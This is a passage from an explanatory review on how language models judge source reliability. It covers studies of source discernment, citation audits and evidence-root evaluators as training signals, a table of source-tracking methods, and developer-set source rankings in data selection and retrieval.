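Finished models are poor at judging sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers after reading a source. The changes correlated at 0.07 with the source's popularity and only 0.03 with its reliability. When models rated each source before answering, the changes correlated at 0.46 with those ratings but only 0.09 with actual reliability. The models therefore did use their ratings, but the ratings were often wrong. Larger and newer models were better at recognising true claims, but not at judging sources.

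### Citation audits as training data

Citation audits such as the irrigation study by Puy and colleagues could teach a model how to trace a claim to its source. But one audit would have little influence in a corpus with thousands of texts that repeat the claim, so developers would need to include the audit many times or turn it into many questions and answers.

Developers could also reward models for checking whether their sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that evaluates the sources an AI agent cites. The evaluator traces each source's support for the main claim to its "evidence root" and counts the different roots. An answer passes if its sources have at least two. Two separate first-hand reports of one event count as two roots, while a report and a paraphrase of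 it count as one.

An evaluator can't easily judge how much independent evidence supports a claim when the documents give no source, as is common for canonical claims. Audits in which people have already traced the evidence could supply test cases. These cases would need to include claims that are badly cited but probably true, such as the 70% figure for irrigation's share of water use. Otherwise, a model might learn to reject any statistic with a poor citation.

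### How far the methods have got

| Method | Where researchers have used it | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Copy detection from shared mistakes | Bookshop listings, simulated sources and answers from AI agents | Whether the chosen value was right |
| One report per chain | News articles, and a simulation with a 1.5-billion-parameter model | False claims accepted or learned |
| Claim-level deduplication | Training and test sets of claims or questions | Overlap between items |
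| Document identifiers | Continued pretraining of models with up to 7 billion parameters | Whether citations were right |
| Web addresses before the text | Pretraining from scratch of models with up to 8 billion parameters | Scores on general benchmarks |
| Tags for reliable and unreliable sources | Fine-tuning, and small models trained from scratch | Use of later statements with the same tags |

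Of these methods, only source labels have been used in pretraining from scratch. No study appears to have tested whether these labels make a model give less weight to a claim that many texts copied from one source.

### Who decides which sources count

Any of these methods could give developers more control over which claims a model learns, and some developers already rank sources. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes software that uses developer-set source priorities, document quality and tie-breaking rules to select which of two near-duplicate documents to remove. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by attaching identifiers only to sources already known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia.

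Hand-set rankings can help when reliability is easy to recognise. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each search result's relevance score by a number for its source type. In a collection of 120 health documents, the share of good results among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. However, they assumed that labels would correctly identify the unreliable sources, and someone spreading a false claim could try to fake a label.

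Even an honest ranking that put journals and United Nations reports above blogs would have favoured the 80% biodiversity figure.
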